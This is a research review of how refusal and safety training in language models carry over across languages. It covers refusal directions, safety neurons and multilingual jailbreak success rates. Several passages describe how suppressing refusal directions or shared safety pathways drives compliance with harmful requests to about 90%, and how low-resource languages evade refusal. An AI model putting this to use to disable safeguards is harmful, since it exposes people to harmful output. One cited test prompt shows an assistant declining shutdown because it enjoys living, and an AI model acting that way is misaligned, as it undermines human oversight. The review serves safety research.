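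Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's error on the text. Training on the text moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which is why there is a minus sign. ∇f is the gradient of a score for the answer, such as its log-probability. The matrix in the middle gives less weight to parameter changes that would disturb the model's other predictions, and λ is a small number that keeps the estimate stable. A text has a large positive influence if training on it would make the answer more probable. In the toy model of refusal training, d_en · d_x is a similar measure without the matrix.

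Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied this method to models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one test prompt, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant declines because it enjoys living and learning. For each model, they found the ten English training texts that most influenced this answer. They then translated the prompt and answer into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the same texts influenced the translations. They did the same with a second prompt, labeled "water".

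In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translated answers. Their influence grew gradually with model size. Measuring this influence is closer to a test of transfer than comparing activations, because it estimates how training in one language affects behavior in another. But there were only 40 estimates for each model size, from two prompts, two languages and ten texts per prompt.

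The ten texts also differed between model sizes, which makes the trend harder to interpret. In the 810-million-parameter model, the texts that most influenced the shutdown answer shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little connection to its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science-fiction passage in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay. A text that matters only because it contains the word "existing" will lose its influence when the answer is in Korean. The smallest model may therefore have linked texts by wording even within English. Paraphrasing the prompt in English would have tested this. If the texts had lost as much influence on the paraphrase as on the Korean translation, language would not have been the main barrier.

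Grosse and colleagues analyzed pretrained models, so their results don't show how fine-tuning examples, including those used in safety training, influence behavior in other languages. Their estimates also describe only small changes around the finished model, so the researchers expect them to miss larger reorganizations during training, which could include the formation of a shared representation.

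### The "opposite of small" experiment

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines in more detail what one model shares between languages. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They broke its activations down into features, patterns of activity that tend to respond to one recognizable thing, such as the idea of smallness. For each prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a map of how features raise or lower one another's activity and affect the answer.

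The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in English, French and Chinese. Together they activated features for largeness, and separate features for the prompt's language helped produce the word "large" or its French or Chinese equivalent.

To test this account, the researchers replaced the features for oppositeness with features for sameness taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. This is stronger evidence than similar activations alone, because it shows that the answer depends on the shared features. However, the replacement worked only when the new features were about four times as active as normal, so the graphs probably leave out part of the mechanism. The shared features for largeness also often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on the words in other languages.

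To find out how general this sharing is, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages and each layer, they calculated

overlap = features active in both versions ÷ features active in either version

For example, if 100 features are active for the English paragraph and 100 for the Chinese one, with 50 in common, the overlap is 50 out of 150 distinct features, or 33%. The researchers made the same calculation for unrelated paragraphs to see how much overlap would occur anyway.

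Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The difference was especially noticeable for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet. This fits the convergence argument, but a comparison of two models can't establish a trend. The models may also have differed in their training data, and Anthropic gives no parameter count for either. The overlap measure is uncertain too, because the researchers had to extract a separate set of features from each model, and one set may have been more accurate than the other.

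A later check by Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, supports the overlap measure but adds no new comparison of model sizes. They noticed that overlap was higher for longer texts, which could have meant that unimportant features were inflating the scores. To test this, they compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more, even though they were not longer on average. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Both results suggest that the model represents meaning more fully as it processes more of the text. The Anthropic team asks readers to treat these updates as preliminary.

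If overlap depends on context, it could be lower for a one-line harmful request than for a long paragraph. The published comparison doesn't show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku's advantage also holds for short prompts.

### Sharing in small models

Small models can develop shared middle layers. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 178 million parameters and 12 layers. The share of English in the training text ranged from 90% to 20%, with the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained one more model without any English.

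The researchers extracted features with cross-layer transcoders, networks that learn to reproduce a model's internal computations using features that can affect several later layers. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

H = −Σ p(l) · log p(l)

Here p(l) is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. After rescaling, the score is 0 for a feature active in only one language and 1 for a feature equally active in all five. A feature equally active in two of the five would score 0.43.

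In every mix, the scores rose in the middle layers and fell toward the end. The model without English had the same pattern, so shared representations can form without a dominant language. Models with 4 layers and about 69 million parameters had similar scores in all layers, and Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern requires a minimum model size. But the smaller models also learned from translated children's stories instead of web text, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. Similar scores across layers don't necessarily mean little sharing, since the scores could be high in every layer.

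The experiment also shows that a model can share representations across languages and still do worse in some of them. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to recombine before the model could represent the words' meaning. Other failures in languages other than English came from weak groups of features in the middle layers and weak activity in the late layers, where the model turns a shared meaning into words.

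Sharing also depends on what a language requires the model to do. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied how models match verbs to their subjects in 29 languages, as in "I run" and "she runs". They used six models from five families. In each test, they ran a model on two prompts with different subjects, then copied the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between words) from the first run into the second. They measured how far this restored the model's preference for the verb form that fits the first subject:

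recovery = (preference after copying − preference before) ÷ (preference in the first run − preference before)

A value of 1 means the head alone restored the whole preference, and 0 means it had no effect. Two languages count as similar if the same heads matter in both.

Languages whose verbs change with the subject relied on similar attention heads, which divided their attention between the subject and other words in similar ways. Chinese and other languages without these verb changes were less similar to this group. English became more similar to it in the third-person singular, where English verbs also change. Two languages can therefore share a mechanism for one operation but not another, and a single overlap score for a whole model does not show this.

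*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) likewise reports shared features for concepts such as grammatical number, including in models trained mostly on English.

### Comparisons within model families

The clearest negative evidence on size comes from Lim and colleagues, who compared Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion. They gave the models multiple-choice questions in many languages and applied the logit lens, which passes activations from a middle layer directly to the model's output stage to show which words the model would favor if it stopped there. For each question, they compared the probability of the answers in the question's language with that of the same answers in English.

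The two smaller Gemma models and the smallest Qwen model favored English in their middle layers. Gemma 2 27B favored the language of the question from layer 22 onward, and the two larger Qwen models showed a similar tendency. In most cases, a model was less accurate in the languages where it relied less on English-like activations, although this relation was weaker in the larger models. Adding a vector that pushed activations toward English improved the smaller models' performance, and pushing the other way reduced it. The shared, English-like activations therefore seem to help the smaller models answer correctly.

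These results seem to contradict Anthropic's, possibly because the two methods measure different things. The logit lens shows which language's words the activations resemble, and Lim and colleagues treat English-like activations as the shared ones. A larger model could represent meaning with the same features in every language and also begin choosing Korean words at an earlier layer. It would then appear more language-specific under the logit lens even though it shares more by Anthropic's measure. No one has applied both methods to the same family of models, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from the difference in method.

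A third kind of measurement is task performance. *Semantic Pivots Enable Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) tested BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. Scores on a word-translation task rose steadily with size in both families. The paper covers more sizes than most of the studies of internal representations, but a larger model could translate better just because it has learned more words, without representing the two languages more similarly.

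### Size, training data and language mix

Larger models usually learn from more text and come from newer generations, and both can increase sharing across languages even when size stays the same. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) compared successive models of similar size and found that the newer ones, which were better in many languages, generally had a larger proportion of neurons active across languages. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) found that the similarity between English and other languages was weaker and less even in Llama 2 7B than in newer Llama models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger.

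The amount of training also affects how much languages share representations. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) followed models through pretraining and found that neurons representing a concept became increasingly shared between languages, especially in the middle layers. A model's parameter count doesn't change during pretraining, so size can't explain this increase.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found that even models trained separately on different languages became steadily more similar as the training text for each grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. This supports the idea that text in any language leads models toward similar representations of the world.

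The effect of the language mix is less clear. Harrasse and colleagues found much the same pattern of sharing whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training text. But even at 90% English, each of the other four languages made up about 2.5% of the text. The low-resource languages in the safety tests make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, so the pattern may not extend to them.

A fair test of size would hold all of this constant, and none of the comparisons above clearly does so across a wide range of sizes. The BLOOM models used in the word-translation study are a reasonable starting point for such a test because their developers released many of them.

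### Better alignment without better transfer

If larger models do share more representations across languages, English fine-tuning would have more opportunity to affect other languages, but would not necessarily do so. To separate sharing from transfer, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, changed how similarly models represent two languages while keeping model size fixed at about 1 billion parameters.

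They did this by changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces a model reads. Every tokenizer had 64,000 pieces, but one divided them among 419 languages and others among 20, 5 or 2. With fewer languages to cover, a tokenizer has more pieces for each and breaks words into fewer fragments. The researchers trained models on one language or on English plus one other language. They measured alignment as the share of sentences whose activations were closest to those of their own translation, and transfer as

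transfer = (error of one-language model − error of two-language model) ÷ error of one-language model

Both models were trained on the same amount of text in the tested language, and "error" is how badly they predicted new text in that language. A positive value means adding the other language helped.

| Languages covered by the tokenizer | First layer with at least 90% alignment, English–German | Average transfer from English | Average transfer into English |
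|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 13 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | 12 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | 11 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | 10 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

The better tokenizers produced high alignment at earlier layers and led models to store more facts in neurons that both languages used, but they had almost no effect on transfer. With every tokenizer, adding English helped French most, made little difference to German and slightly harmed Arabic and Chinese.

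This is good evidence that higher alignment scores don't guarantee more transfer, though it has limits. Alignment improved mainly in the first nine of the 16 layers. It was already high in the later layers with every tokenizer, and transfer might depend more on those layers. Transfer was also measured as a net effect, so competition between two languages for a small model's parameters could cancel out a real benefit from sharing. Finally, the models were tested on predicting text after pretraining, not on refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning.

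Fine-tuning experiments by Veitsman and colleagues are consistent with this. Aligning a small XLM-R model's representations across languages greatly improved transfer when English training changed only the final layer, but hardly affected it when training changed every parameter. The benefit also depended on the task. With the rest of the model frozen, one combination of alignment methods improved sentence classification but made the model 1 to 4 percentage points less accurate at labeling each word's part of speech.

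One explanation, based on a comparison of gradients, is that aligning the languages did little to prepare the model for task training. The parameter changes that aligned the languages were often nearly at right angles to those that taught the task, particularly when one objective concerned whole sentences and the other single words. A small step toward one objective therefore had almost no immediate effect on the other. Full fine-tuning also gave higher accuracy to begin with, so there was less room for improvement.

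Transfer still requires some sharing, because English training couldn't affect the answers to Zulu prompts if the two languages used entirely separate parts of the model. But the shared part doesn't have to represent harm. For example, a model could learn from English training to begin more of its answers with an English apology, whatever the language of the prompt, and this would raise its refusal rate on Zulu prompts.

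Refusal can carry over to another language because of what a request means only if the conditions from the toy model also hold. English training must link refusal to a shared representation of harm, and the harm signal must be strong enough in the target language. Average similarity between sentences and their translations doesn't directly measure either condition.

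## Whether refusal uses the same internal features in every language

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 looked directly for the internal activity behind refusal. Models seem to rely largely on the same features across the languages in which they usually refuse harmful requests. The overlap is generally weaker in languages where they often fail to refuse, but the studies disagree about by how much.

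### Comparing refusal directions

To find a refusal direction in a real network, researchers calculate the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts, which corresponds to d_en in the toy model. This difference may also reflect the prompts' topics, so it counts as a refusal direction only if changing the model's activations along it changes how often the model refuses.

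Researchers can compare refusal directions from two languages by measuring the angle between them, usually as a cosine. They can also intervene, for example by weakening or strengthening activity along the German direction while the model processes Korean prompts. If weakening it stops the model from refusing in Korean, Korean refusals depend on features that the German direction captures. A small angle alone can't show this dependence.

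### Strong transfer where the model already refuses

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, compared refusal directions in 14 languages. They translated English prompts with Google Translate and tested 572 harmful prompts per language on several models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. A classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or compliance.

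When the researchers suppressed the English direction, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in every language where the models had usually refused. Suppressing directions from German, Chinese and Thai had a similar effect, raising compliance to about 90% or more. The directions were nearly parallel in the layers where they most affected refusal. General damage to the models probably doesn't explain the rise in compliance, because suppressing the English direction in Llama cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2% but lowered the MMLU exam score only from 68.5 to 68.0.

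Strengthening the English, German or Thai direction instead brought compliance close to zero in most languages. A model pushed toward refusal may also refuse harmless requests, so this result doesn't make the method a practical safeguard.

Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful Yoruba prompts, compared with 1.9% of English ones. Strengthening the English refusal direction in Gemma still left compliance in Yoruba at 28%, down from 58%. A refusal direction derived from Yoruba also had little effect in most other languages, particularly in Llama and Qwen.

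The Yoruba direction may be weak because of the method. Wang and colleagues calculated each direction only from harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse, and chose among candidate directions by their effect on refusal. A model that rarely refuses in Yoruba provides little data for either step. Their conclusion that directions transfer between "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which a model reliably refuses, is therefore partly a result of the method.

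### Why refusals still fail in some languages

If the refusal direction is nearly the same in every language, something else must explain why models refuse less in some of them. Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when the two kinds of prompts form tight groups that are far apart.

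| Language | Llama, compliance | Llama, separation | Qwen, compliance | Qwen, separation | Gemma, compliance | Gemma, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

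The explanation fits Gemma well, but not Llama or Qwen. In both, Yoruba has the second-best separation in the table and by far the highest compliance. German has the poorest separation in Llama, yet Llama is almost as safe in German as in English. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba prompts form compact groups, which raises the separation score even though the groups are close together. If so, the score is a poor measure of what their explanation requires.

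Another intervention supports them better. The harmful prompts that the models answered had activations between those of harmless prompts and those of refused ones. When the researchers shifted these activations toward those of refused prompts, the models refused at least 75% of the prompts they had previously answered. The models could therefore refuse in these languages once the signal was strong enough. But the six languages tested did not include Yoruba.

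### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful prompts before any intervention and after a direction from each language was suppressed.

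| Suppressed direction | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Compliance here means any reply other than a refusal, including confused answers. In Belarusian, for example, the model complied with about 24% of the harmful prompts before the intervention but gave harmful answers to only 16%.

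The Bashkir and Tajik columns are hard to read directly because the model complied with most of these prompts from the start. Ivanova therefore calculated the share of the remaining refusals that each intervention removed:

share removed = (compliance after − compliance before) ÷ (1 − compliance before)

By this measure, suppressing the English direction removed about 81% of the refusals in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik. The model seldom refuses in these languages, but when it does, it seems to use features that it also uses to refuse in English. Suppressing the Belarusian direction removed 93% of refusals in English but only 13% in Bashkir.

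Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, and that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any of the languages. The second claim is too strong for Tajik, whose direction removed 63% of the refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English. It is more accurate for Bashkir, since suppressing the Bashkir direction hardly affected refusal in English and made the model refuse more often in Bashkir.

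The angle between two directions did not reliably predict their effects. At the layer where Ivanova extracted them, the Bashkir and Tajik directions were nearly at right angles to the English one, yet the Tajik direction still changed the model's behavior in Belarusian. The Bashkir direction was more similar to the English one in later layers but was still not effective in English. Comparing directions at one layer can therefore miss similarities at other layers, though these may not affect refusal.

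Strengthening the English direction lowered compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but left it at 41% in Bashkir, down from 88%, and at 43% in Tajik, down from 92%. Separation scores in this model also fit Wang and colleagues' explanation better, at 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.10 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir.

Translation quality could explain some of this. Ivanova translated the prompts with Google's translation service, checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir translations. Garbled prompts would make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart, and the model would probably refuse fewer of them.

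### Literal and localized prompts in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues found even less overlap in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They used the toy model's formula (the cosine times the relative length) to calculate what share of the English refusal direction reappears in the corresponding difference for another language. They did this for two versions of the same harmful prompts. For the first, native speakers corrected literal translations from English. For the second, they rewrote those translations to suit local culture and ways of speaking. The table gives the results at layer 16 for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with the literal version first.

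| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Swahili in Llama was the only combination that retained more than 10%. Its direction had a cosine of 0.46 with the English direction, and its difference was about 0.59 times as long as the English one, almost the same as the weaker case in the toy model (0.5 and 0.6). In the other combinations, the two directions were nearly at right angles, so the angle accounts for most of the loss.

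Localizing the prompts instead of translating them literally from English never changed the share by more than about three percentage points, so cultural wording is unlikely to be the main reason for the low values.

These values are much lower than expected, given that Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel directions. Differences in method may explain part of the gap. In Llama, Wang and colleagues saw the greatest similarity around layer 12, not layer 16. Oppong and colleagues also had no comparison language, such as German, in which Llama refuses reliably, so it isn't clear how low the share can fall before refusals begin to fail. They did not intervene on the models, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

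Their evidence about behavior is also mixed. The average probability that a model would produce a standard refusal phrase was about 1% for both versions of the prompts, but a model can refuse in other words or in another language. Native speakers who read the answers found much repetition in Twi and corrupted script in Amharic, which suggests poor language ability. But in one example, Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili.

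### Neurons and pathways that languages share

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, examined smaller units than a direction. They worked with individual rows and columns of the attention layers, which they call neurons. For each language, they selected the neurons that strongly affected the model's output on harmful prompts but not on ordinary ones. They then kept only those also selected for English, which made up less than 0.3% of all neurons.

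Miao and colleagues selected neurons from a different part of each layer, where Li and colleagues had found neurons that promote toxic words in several languages. They then looked for pathways, or links between safety neurons in neighboring layers. Two neurons counted as linked if they tended to be active together specifically on harmful prompts, or if changing the first had an unusually large effect on the second. The shared pathways are the links that a language has in common with English.

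Both teams suppressed the shared units and, for comparison, an equal number of random ones. The next table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) across non-English languages on AdvBench-x, a translated version of AdvBench.

| Units and model | Before | Random units suppressed | Shared units suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3% | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Neurons, Qwen3 8B | 18.1% | 18.4% | 27.6% |
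| Pathways, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4% | 31.2% | 52.7% |
| Pathways, Qwen3 8B | 32.5% | 32.3% | 91.7% |

The shared units clearly contribute to refusal, but the two studies give different impressions of how much refusal depends on them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, suppressing all of a language's safety neurons raised the average attack success rate by 26 to 37 points across both benchmarks, while suppressing only the shared ones raised it by 6 to 12. These figures don't support their description of the two effects as comparable. Only the first average includes English, but the difference still suggests that many refusals depend on neurons that aren't shared.

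In the pathway study, the shared pathways account for much more of the effect. In one model, Qwen3 8B, suppressing the shared safety pathways alone raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 91.7%, more than the 82.7% from suppressing all the safety pathways. The larger intervention may have made some answers unusable, or some of the other pathways may reduce refusal.

### Strengthening the shared units

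Both teams then tried to improve safety by training only the units they had identified in English, which made up between 0.46% and 0.71% of each model's parameters. The training data paired harmful English prompts with refusals and included translations of these pairs into other languages. Each team also trained a version on only the English examples. The table gives average ASRs across all tested languages, including English, with AdvBench-x first and MultiJail second.

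| Units and model | Before | English examples only | Examples in all training languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Gemma 2 9B | 7.8% / 10.9% | 42.9% / 23.5% | 0.3% / 1.6% |
| Neurons, Qwen3 8B | 15.6% / 19.9% | 12.2% / 21.7% | 1.1% / 8.8% |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% / 31.5% | 7.2% / 11.0% | 0.2% / 2.2% |
| Pathways, Gemma 2 9B | 3.8% / 12.3% | 1.2% / 3.9% | 0.2% / 2.3% |
| Pathways, Qwen3 8B | 22.8% / 15.2% | 5.9% / 23.4% | 1.8% / 8.3% |

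Training on multilingual examples worked well in every case, but training on English examples alone gave inconsistent results. In Gemma, English-only training of the neurons made the model far less safe, while the same training of the pathways made it safer. The pathway study's results for Qwen3 are uncertain because another set of results gives the model's starting rates as 14.4% and 28.1%, so 23.4% on MultiJail could be either a rise or a fall.

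The weakest languages improved the most. After multilingual training of the pathways in Llama, the attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali and from 37.8% to 5.7% in Swahili. On AdvBench-x, the rate fell from over 40% to about 2% or less in both languages.

Choosing the right pathways to train mattered more in Qwen3 8B than in Llama. When Miao and colleagues trained an equal number of randomly chosen pathways in Llama, the attack success rate on MultiJail still fell from 31.9% to 9.0%, compared with 5.0% for the selected pathways, so most of the benefit came from the training examples. In Qwen3 8B, training random pathways lowered the rate only from 28.1% to 26.9%, while training the selected ones lowered it to 8.3%.

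Miao and colleagues explain the need for multilingual examples with an approximation similar to the toy model. Let g_en and g_x be the gradients of the model's error on refusal examples in English and in language x, restricted to the shared pathways. After a small training step of size η,

change in error in language x ≈ −η · (g_en · g_x + α · |g_x|²)

where α is the weight of the examples in language x. The first term lowers the error only if the two gradients point in similar directions. The second always lowers it, because it comes from direct training in language x. With English examples alone, α is 0 and transfer depends entirely on the first term. Two languages can therefore share many pathways and still transfer poorly if training in each would change those pathways differently.

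The models improved even in languages left out of this training. Both teams repeated the training, leaving out one language at a time, and tested the model in that language. In the pathway study, Gemma's average attack success rate on MultiJail in the omitted languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. In the neuron study, Llama's attack success rate in Bengali fell from around 70% to about 15%. These models learned from several languages, so the results don't show transfer from English alone.

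### Which fault best explains the failures

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't understand the request, doesn't recognize the harm, or recognizes it and complies anyway. Lack of understanding can't be the main reason Llama fails to refuse in Bengali. The model gave Bengali answers that a judge rated as harmful, and most of these disappeared after training that included no Bengali examples and so could hardly have taught Llama to understand the language.

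The models didn't improve by learning to refuse almost everything. In the pathway study, refusals of ordinary exam questions in several languages stayed below 1% after training. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, refusals fell in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3 8B.

It is harder to tell whether the models recognized the harm. Miao and colleagues argue that the models understood harmful requests but did not pass them to the pathways that produce refusals. That would be the third fault, and it could mean that the refusal rule is tied to language. But refusal directions capture a late stage of processing, as Wang and colleagues point out, and a model must detect harm before it can refuse. A weak refusal signal could therefore come from weak detection or from a poor connection between detection and refusal. Strengthening the refusal direction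 could repair either fault, so these interventions can't distinguish them.

Aziz and colleagues measured harm signals separately from refusal and found them weaker in low-resource languages, which supports weak detection as the cause of failures. Together with the evidence for shared directions, this suggests that languages partly share a refusal mechanism, but that it often receives too weak a harm signal. The best-supported explanation for failures in languages that a model handles reasonably well is therefore that the model doesn't fully recognize the harm. None of these studies shows a model recognizing harm as clearly as it does in English and still complying.

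The model may well understand Twi, Amharic, Bashkir and Tajik poorly. Its answers in Twi and Amharic were often confused, and the high compliance rates in Bashkir and Tajik may include many confused replies. With a stronger English direction, compliance was still over 40% in both Bashkir and Tajik. The model's refusal mechanism may work less well in these languages, or the intervention may have been too weak.

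### No clean test of model size

None of the five studies tests whether larger models share more of their refusal mechanism between languages. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B and 14B but didn't analyze the effect of size. Ivanova used only the 14B model. Oppong and colleagues used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the neuron and pathway studies tested one size per model family.

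Results from two papers allow a rough comparison between sizes of Qwen2.5. Wang and colleagues report that the 7B model complied with 9.6% of harmful prompts in English and 74.0% in Yoruba. Ivanova reports 4.9% and 61.5% for the 14B model. The larger model's compliance rate was thus about half as high in English but only about a sixth lower in Yoruba. Its separation score for Yoruba was also much lower (0.09 compared with 0.29), even though it refused more often. The two papers may have measured separation at different layers, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to model size.

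A better test would apply one method to several sizes of Qwen2.5 and search every layer for the best match between languages. It would also need to measure the harm signal separately from refusal, because a larger model could refuse more in Yoruba either by detecting harm better or by connecting the harm signal more strongly to refusal.
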